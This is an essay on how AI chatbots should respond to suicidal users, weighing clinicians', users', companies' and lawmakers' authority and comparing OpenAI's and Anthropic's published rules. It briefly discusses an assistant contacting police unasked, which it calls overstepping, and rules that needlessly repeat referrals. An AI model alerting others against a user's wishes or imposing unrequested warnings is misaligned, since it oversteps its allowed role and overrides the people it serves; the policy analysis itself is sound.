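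Suicide attempts are much harder to study. To detect even a one-fifth drop in the share of people who attempt suicide, from 1.0% to 0.8%, a trial would need about 35,000 people in each group. Researchers would also have to follow them for months and find out who had attempted suicide, probably from hospital records, which miss untreated attempts.

Even 35,000 may be far too few, because one exchange with a chatbot is unlikely to prevent a fifth of all attempts. If asking about barriers led 3 more people in every 100 to seek help, and that help halved their risk of an attempt from 1% to 0.5%, attempts in the whole group would fall only from 1% to 0.985%. Detecting that difference would take almost seven million people per group.

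Most evidence about chatbot replies will therefore concern intermediate outcomes, such as contact with another person, suicidal thoughts a week later or willingness to disclose again. Feeling less hopeless ten minutes after a conversation is easy to measure but may not last. Reaching a person who can help is a better guide to whether a reply helped, but unless researchers also ask how the contact went, a bad call to a crisis line would count as a success.

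Companies could make small trials more useful by agreeing to measure the same outcomes at the same follow-up times. Researchers could then pool the results, including the few suicide attempts in each trial. Pooling might never show that one reply prevents more attempts than another, but it could reveal a large harm that no single trial would detect.

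## Whose view should prevail when they conflict

A large enough trial could show whether repeating a referral gets more suicidal users to talk to another person than asking what is stopping them. It could not show how much privacy a user should give up for a better chance of survival, because people who agree on every fact can still value privacy differently.

### Separating facts from values

Most real conflicts involve both what a response does and how much each outcome matters. In a hypothetical example, for every 1,000 users who have declined a crisis line, repeating the referral leads 30 more to talk to another person and 50 more to abandon the chat. Repeating it is then worthwhile only to someone who would accept at least 50 ÷ 30, or about 1.7, abandoned chats for each extra conversation with a person. A psychiatrist who would accept two would repeat the referral, while a user who thinks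 the two outcomes matter equally would not.

More research might narrow this disagreement but not end it. If most of the 50 had gone to bed and come back the next day, few people would worry about losing contact with them for a night. If several had attempted suicide, even the psychiatrist would hesitate. So it makes sense to ask what each side expects to happen before arguing about principles.

Suicidal users and clinicians may share more values than their preferences suggest. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 66% of participants with suicidal ideation in the past year said that staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was a very or extremely important goal. Participants with ideation still favoured crisis resources and handoffs less than those without. Perhaps they want to stay safe but doubt that a stranger would help, a belief researchers could test.

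Facts and values can't be completely separated, though. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. A clinician might want a large trial before chatbots stop repeating referrals, while a user might want one before they start. These two may read the existing studies in the same way but disagree about who should have to prove their case. Choosing what to measure also involves values, since researchers who count talking to another human as success assume that this is what the user needs.

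David Sackett, one of the founders of evidence-based medicine, and his colleagues defined it as integrating the best research evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's values. The American Psychological Association adopted a similar definition in 2005. Neither definition ranks the three, so a clinician whose patient rejects the best-supported treatment still has to make a judgement. Brian Haynes and colleagues made a similar point in 2002, writing that decisions are made by people rather than by evidence.

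Clinical expertise is the hardest of the three for a chatbot to supply, because nobody with clinical training has met the user. Learning what the user values is easier, and the chatbot should ask rather than infer it from surveys. In the Varadarajan survey, about as many people ranked immediate connection to a human first as ranked it last, so a chatbot that went by the average would misjudge both groups.

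### The authority of clinicians

The argument for letting clinicians decide is that they have seen how suicidal crises tend to go, and that the worst mistake is irreversible. A user could die because the chatbot deferred to a wish they held for an hour, whereas a user annoyed by one question too many can come back tomorrow.

The main objection to deferring to clinicians is that they are trained to reduce danger, but that training gives them no special authority over how much privacy or freedom a person should give up for safety. Clinicians also disagree with one another about what makes a good reply, as OpenAI's panel did.

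Defenders can reply that a person in crisis may not be expressing their own settled values. Whether this justifies overriding someone depends partly on their decision-making capacity. Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso's widely used account says that people have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason about their options and state a choice. Suicidal ideation doesn't by itself remove any of these abilities. Capacity also varies from one decision to another. A man may be too depressed to take in evidence that his family would miss him, yet still be able to decide whether his sister should see what he wrote.

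The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism means interfering with a choice that may not be voluntary, at least for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism means overriding a voluntary choice. Soft paternalism is enough to support most of the clinicians' case, because suicidal crises are often short and many people in them are torn about dying. It justifies asking another question, suggesting a delay or urging the person not to be alone, but not controlling them indefinitely.

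Some critics reject even soft paternalism when it involves force. Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who opposed coercion in psychiatry, argued in 1986 that suicidal people should be free to accept or refuse help. His position gives too little weight to people who are later glad that someone stopped them. It is also a much stronger objection to forced admission than to a chatbot that mentions a crisis line twice, because the user can ignore the chatbot.

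Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed a compromise in 1989, in which the capacity a person needs rises with the danger of the choice. Critics such as Mark Wicclair pointed out that the same person could then count as competent to accept help but not to decline it, which lets a professional override someone while claiming to respect their autonomy. It is more honest to admit overriding the person and give the reason, especially for a chatbot company, which can't reliably assess anyone's capacity from a few messages and shouldn't claim to.

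### What suicidal users know

A chatbot can't help suicidal users if its responses drive them away, and those users know best what makes them leave. Some have nobody else who would notice that they had left. In the Varadarajan survey, 16.3% of participants said AI was their only support, and 70% of that group, or about 23 people, had experienced suicidal ideation in the past year.

Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* quotes an anonymous commenter who credits ChatGPT with their survival. They valued being able to "openly say I was suicidal and not have someone call the police". An alert might have brought them help in time during some other crisis, but they probably wouldn't have told the chatbot they were suicidal if they had expected it to alert anyone.

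Psychotherapy research gives this argument some support. In 2018 Joshua Swift and colleagues pooled 53 studies and found that clients did better when therapists accommodated their preferences, by 0.28 of a standard deviation. So a randomly chosen client whose preferences were accommodated would do better than one whose preferences weren't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if accommodation made no difference. Clients whose preferences were not accommodated also had 1.79 times the odds of dropping out. If 20% of the accommodated clients dropped out, about 31% of the others would.

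Giving people their preferred treatment has a better-established effect on dropout than on symptoms. In a 2020 meta-analysis of only randomised trials, Emma Windle and colleagues also found that people who got their preferred treatment were less likely to drop out, but they found no clear improvement in depression or anxiety. Dropout is also more relevant to chatbots, because users can leave by closing a window.

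These studies don't show that a user should be able to rule out all outside help. The participants mostly chose between treatments that clinicians considered acceptable, such as medication and talking therapy, and few were in a suicidal crisis. The research better supports letting a user choose between a text line and a phone call, or between a counsellor and a friend.

The strongest objection to following users' wishes is that a crisis may change what they ask for. Techdirt's essay, though sympathetic to chatbot users, cites the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention on how thinking becomes less flexible during a suicidal crisis and people lose access to their usual ways of coping. Users can also know what drives them away without knowing what will keep them alive.

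One answer is to ask people in advance. Some psychiatric patients write statements while they are well about how they want others to treat them in a crisis. Mark de Jong and colleagues pooled trials of such statements in 2016 and found that they reduced compulsory admissions by 23%. The patients had severe mental illness and wrote the statements for services that knew them, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots. The idea does, however. To a user who has lived with recurring suicidal thoughts and is having a better day, a chatbot could write:

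> If things get bad again, how would you like me to respond? Is there someone I should suggest you contact, or anything I should avoid saying? If you tell me you might act on the thoughts, I'll still urge you to get help straight away.

The user should be able to read and change whatever the chatbot stores. The last sentence of the message matters because the user learns from it which wish the chatbot will not follow.

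Users should also have a say in the design of the product, which is different from choosing a response for themselves. Tang and colleagues describe what users know as "experiential expertise", and observe that AI companies usually design refusals with little input from users or clinicians. Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969) is useful for judging how much influence such input has. She placed consultation well below shared power, because the people in charge can ignore what they hear. One focus group with attempt survivors would count only as consultation. The process behind the Delphi guidelines gave advocates with lived experience real power, because any statement that too few of them endorsed was dropped.

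Karolina Krysinska and colleagues used the same method in 2023 to develop guidelines for involving people with lived experience in suicide research. Even a well-run panel will underrepresent people who are still in crisis or who distrust institutions, so it can't replace asking the person who is writing to the chatbot.

### The public and the law

Only law can force an unwilling company to act. It can also protect people who would never sit on an advisory panel, and legislators can consider others who bear the consequences, such as parents and ambulance crews. Unlike product managers, legislators who write bad rules can be voted out.

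However, most voters have never been suicidal, and legislators tend to act after a shocking death. Partnership on AI lists legal mandates that contradict one another or lack supporting evidence among the problems companies face. The Techdirt essay expresses doubt that a US government whose health officials make false claims about vaccines and antidepressants would know what is best for suicidal users.

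A reader commented under the essay that the same reasoning would count against regulating vaccines and antidepressants, which is a fair objection. The risk of bad officials is a reason to base laws on evidence and review them, but it doesn't make companies better judges. Still, the essay's account of social media is a warning, because companies there responded to similar pressure by making conversations about suicide less visible and harder to have. Laws such as SB 243 can require a protocol and a referral without prescribing the rest of the conversation.

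The public's view has the strongest claim to prevail on questions that go beyond any one conversation, such as what a company may do with users' disclosures, how it must protect children and whether it must tell people when a stranger may read their messages. The claim is much weaker on the wording of replies, because legislatures know no more than clinicians about whether, for example, the second sentence should be a question, and statutes are harder to correct than clinical guidance.

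### Companies decide by default

A chatbot has to reply to the next suicidal user whether or not anyone has finished a trial or passed a law, so the company that runs it has to choose how it replies. Companies also have some advantages in making this choice, because they hold the transcripts, can compare replies on a large scale and can correct a bad one within days.

But nobody chose chatbot companies for this role, and their interests differ from their users'. Saltz and Leibowicz note that product teams may want to keep a conversation going or make users like the chatbot even when neither is safe. Legal risk can instead push a company to have its chatbot say as little as possible. A chatbot could therefore talk too much or too little about suicide for reasons unrelated to the user.

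Companies can reply that they publish their rules so that others can criticise them. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "understand, and help shape". Publishing the rules is valuable because it is hard for people to challenge rules they can't read. But people who can only comment are still near the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder.

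### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the instructions its models receive. "Root" rules come from OpenAI, and nobody else can override them. Instructions that OpenAI can vary between products rank second, followed by those of developers (the businesses that build on its models) and then those of users. OpenAI also sets some defaults that developers or users may change.

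| What OpenAI tells the model | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Don't encourage or enable self-harm, and advise immediate help if danger is imminent | Only OpenAI |
| Don't undermine the user's relationships with other people | Only OpenAI |
| Don't share private information without authorisation | Only OpenAI |
| Acknowledge feelings, gently suggest more support where appropriate, and never "change or quit the conversation" | Developers and users |

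These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the main changes in an August 2026 update, and none concerns self-harm by adults, so the division of authority is probably unchanged.

The last row gives business customers a lot of power. An online shop could tell its assistant to end any conversation about suicide, although the assistant would still have to urge the user to get immediate help if the danger were imminent. OpenAI trusts that developers who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". Competition is a weak safeguard here because people don't usually choose a shop for how its assistant treats suicidal customers.

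It is less clear how much power users have. Under the ranking, a user could tell ChatGPT to stop suggesting support, and it should comply unless danger is imminent. But OpenAI also states that in its own consumer products, customisation and personalisation should never override principles above the lowest level, "guideline". If this covers users' own requests, users lose the choice that the ranking gives them.

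OpenAI seems not to want the model itself to contact the police. In one of its examples, a user is worried about a stranger outside their home, and OpenAI labels a reply in which the assistant calls the police unasked as "Overstepping". No example covers suicide. However, preventing imminent harm and protecting private information are both root rules, and OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. A model that could send messages should therefore presumably not alert anyone about a suicidal user on its own initiative. The *Model Spec* governs only the model, so this does not apply to the human reviewers who may notify a trusted contact.

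In OpenAI's model answer to a US user who says they might kill themselves, the chatbot acknowledges the user's pain, suggests talking to someone they trust, and gives a number to call and one to text. It doesn't ask whether they are thinking of acting now, though there is better evidence that asking directly is safe than there is for almost anything else a chatbot could do. OpenAI could add the question without deciding whose values should prevail.

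Teenagers' wishes carry less weight than adults'. OpenAI tells its models to take extra care when users under 18 bring up self-harm or suicide, or ask the chatbot to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgement. Businesses, which Anthropic calls operators, can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against them. Claude must refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information "in situations that involve a risk to human life", whatever the operator's instructions. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as nothing indicates that they are at risk.

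Claude's constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, cautions against applying a rule such as "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" to people it doesn't help, because a model trained this way might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. It accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". That test favours the user's settled wishes over those of the moment, much as an advance statement does. The constitution also says Claude should show people who rely on it emotionally that it cares about their having other support.

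This approach leaves a lot to interpretation. "A risk to human life" could mean any suicidal ideation or only an imminent attempt, and the rule doesn't specify how often Claude should make the referral. In the September audit, Claude Opus 5.5 almost never repeated a declined referral, whatever the danger. Readers could disagree about whether it had followed the rule by making the first referral or broken it by not making another. The rule therefore doesn't settle the conflict between a clinician who would persist and a user who wants the subject dropped.

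### Four rules and three conflicts

Four possible rules for settling such conflicts are:

- **Clinicians decide.** The chatbot does what most suicide prevention specialists would advise.
- **Users decide.** The user's stated wish settles whether the chatbot refers them, alerts anyone or keeps talking, however great the danger.
- **Facts and values are split.** Research settles the factual part. Where values remain in dispute, users decide matters that mainly affect themselves, and the law decides matters that affect others.
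- **User choice narrows as risk rises.** The user's wish prevails when danger is low, and counts for less once they disclose an intention to act, a plan or an attempt under way.

The first case is a user who has had passive suicidal ideation for years, knows the crisis line number and wants the chatbot to stop mentioning it. Under three of the rules, it clearly should stop. There is no good evidence that repetition helps, so the rule that separates facts from values gives no reason to override the user's wish. Specialists would probably agree once the chatbot had asked about immediate danger and about what puts the user off calling. A banner can remain as a quieter reminder.

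The rules lead to different responses if the same user says they may act tonight. If users decide, the chatbot still can't mention the crisis line. Clinicians would bring it up again, and so would a chatbot that followed the narrowing rule. The split rule gives no firm answer, because nobody has tested a repeated referral at that moment and the user's family also has a stake in the outcome. Letting users decide looks worst here, because avoiding one unwanted sentence matters less than a chance that the person gets help.

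The second user will talk about suicide only if the chatbot promises that nobody will call the police. No rule justifies a false promise, so the chatbot has to explain what the company actually does. If users' views prevail, the company never sends the police without the user's consent. Trans Lifeline, a peer-run crisis line in the United States, already works this way. Most clinicians would keep emergency services as a last resort. Under the narrowing rule, a company would call them only if an attempt was under way or about to happen and the user refused other help.

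Much is unknown about the benefits and harms of police visits to suicidal users. Even if researchers could measure them, someone would still have to make a value judgment about how much unwanted intervention is acceptable for each life saved. A user could answer part of that question beforehand by naming a friend to alert, or a mental health team they would rather see than a police officer.

In the third conflict, a legislature reacts to a death by proposing that chatbots give a crisis line number and end the conversation whenever a user mentions suicide. No representative poll has shown that most people want this, and many users and most clinicians would object. Saltz and Leibowicz conclude that immediately ending the conversation and displaying a number doesn't necessarily provide adequate support by clinical standards. The narrowing rule limits the user's choices rather than the public's,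 but it doesn't justify leaving someone alone as their danger grows.

Separating facts from values is most useful here, because the proposal could rest on two different beliefs. Some supporters may believe that stopping the conversation saves lives. No direct evidence supports this factual claim, and the legislature should ask for some before banning anything. Others may believe that a machine should not be the confidant of a person in despair, whatever the effect. A democracy can legislate on that belief, but supporters should then admit that some users may get less help as a result.

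| Conflict | Clinicians decide | Users decide | Facts and values split | Choice narrows with risk | Where the rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User wants no more hotline messages | Pause at low risk, resume if it rises | Stop | Stop unless research shows that repeating helps | Stop until the user discloses intent | Stop repeating the number at low risk |
| User fears the police | Last resort only | Never without consent | Depends on unknown effects and on choices made in advance | Only for an attempt under way or about to happen | No police for thoughts alone, and no false promises |
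| Public wants the chatbot to stop talking | Mostly keep talking | Keep talking if the user wants to | Keep talking unless stopping proves safer or the law forbids such talk on principle | Keep talking, and urge help more as danger grows | Don't end the chat on an untested belief that this is safer |

The rules lead to the same response more often than the public debate suggests, and they differ mostly over people who say they are about to attempt suicide. The narrowing rule handles those cases best because it gives priority to the user's view when a mistake would do little harm and to the clinician's when a mistake could be fatal. OpenAI already does something similar by training ChatGPT to respond differently to an ordinary-looking request if the user showed signs of distress earlier.

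A company that adopts the narrowing rule has to judge how much danger someone is in, but nobody can predict suicide reliably. It should therefore base the thresholds on what the user has disclosed, such as an intention to act tonight, rather than on a forecast. Users may learn to hide their intentions if disclosing them means losing too much control, so the chatbot's first response when a user crosses a threshold should be mild, such as repeating a referral or offering to help write a message to a friend.

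Setting each threshold is again partly a value judgment. A company could ask a panel of clinicians and a panel of people with lived experience to vote separately on each proposed threshold, and adopt only those that both panels endorse and that meet any legal minimum. If the panels can't agree, the company should publish both votes and its own choice, so that users can find out before a crisis whose view it followed.
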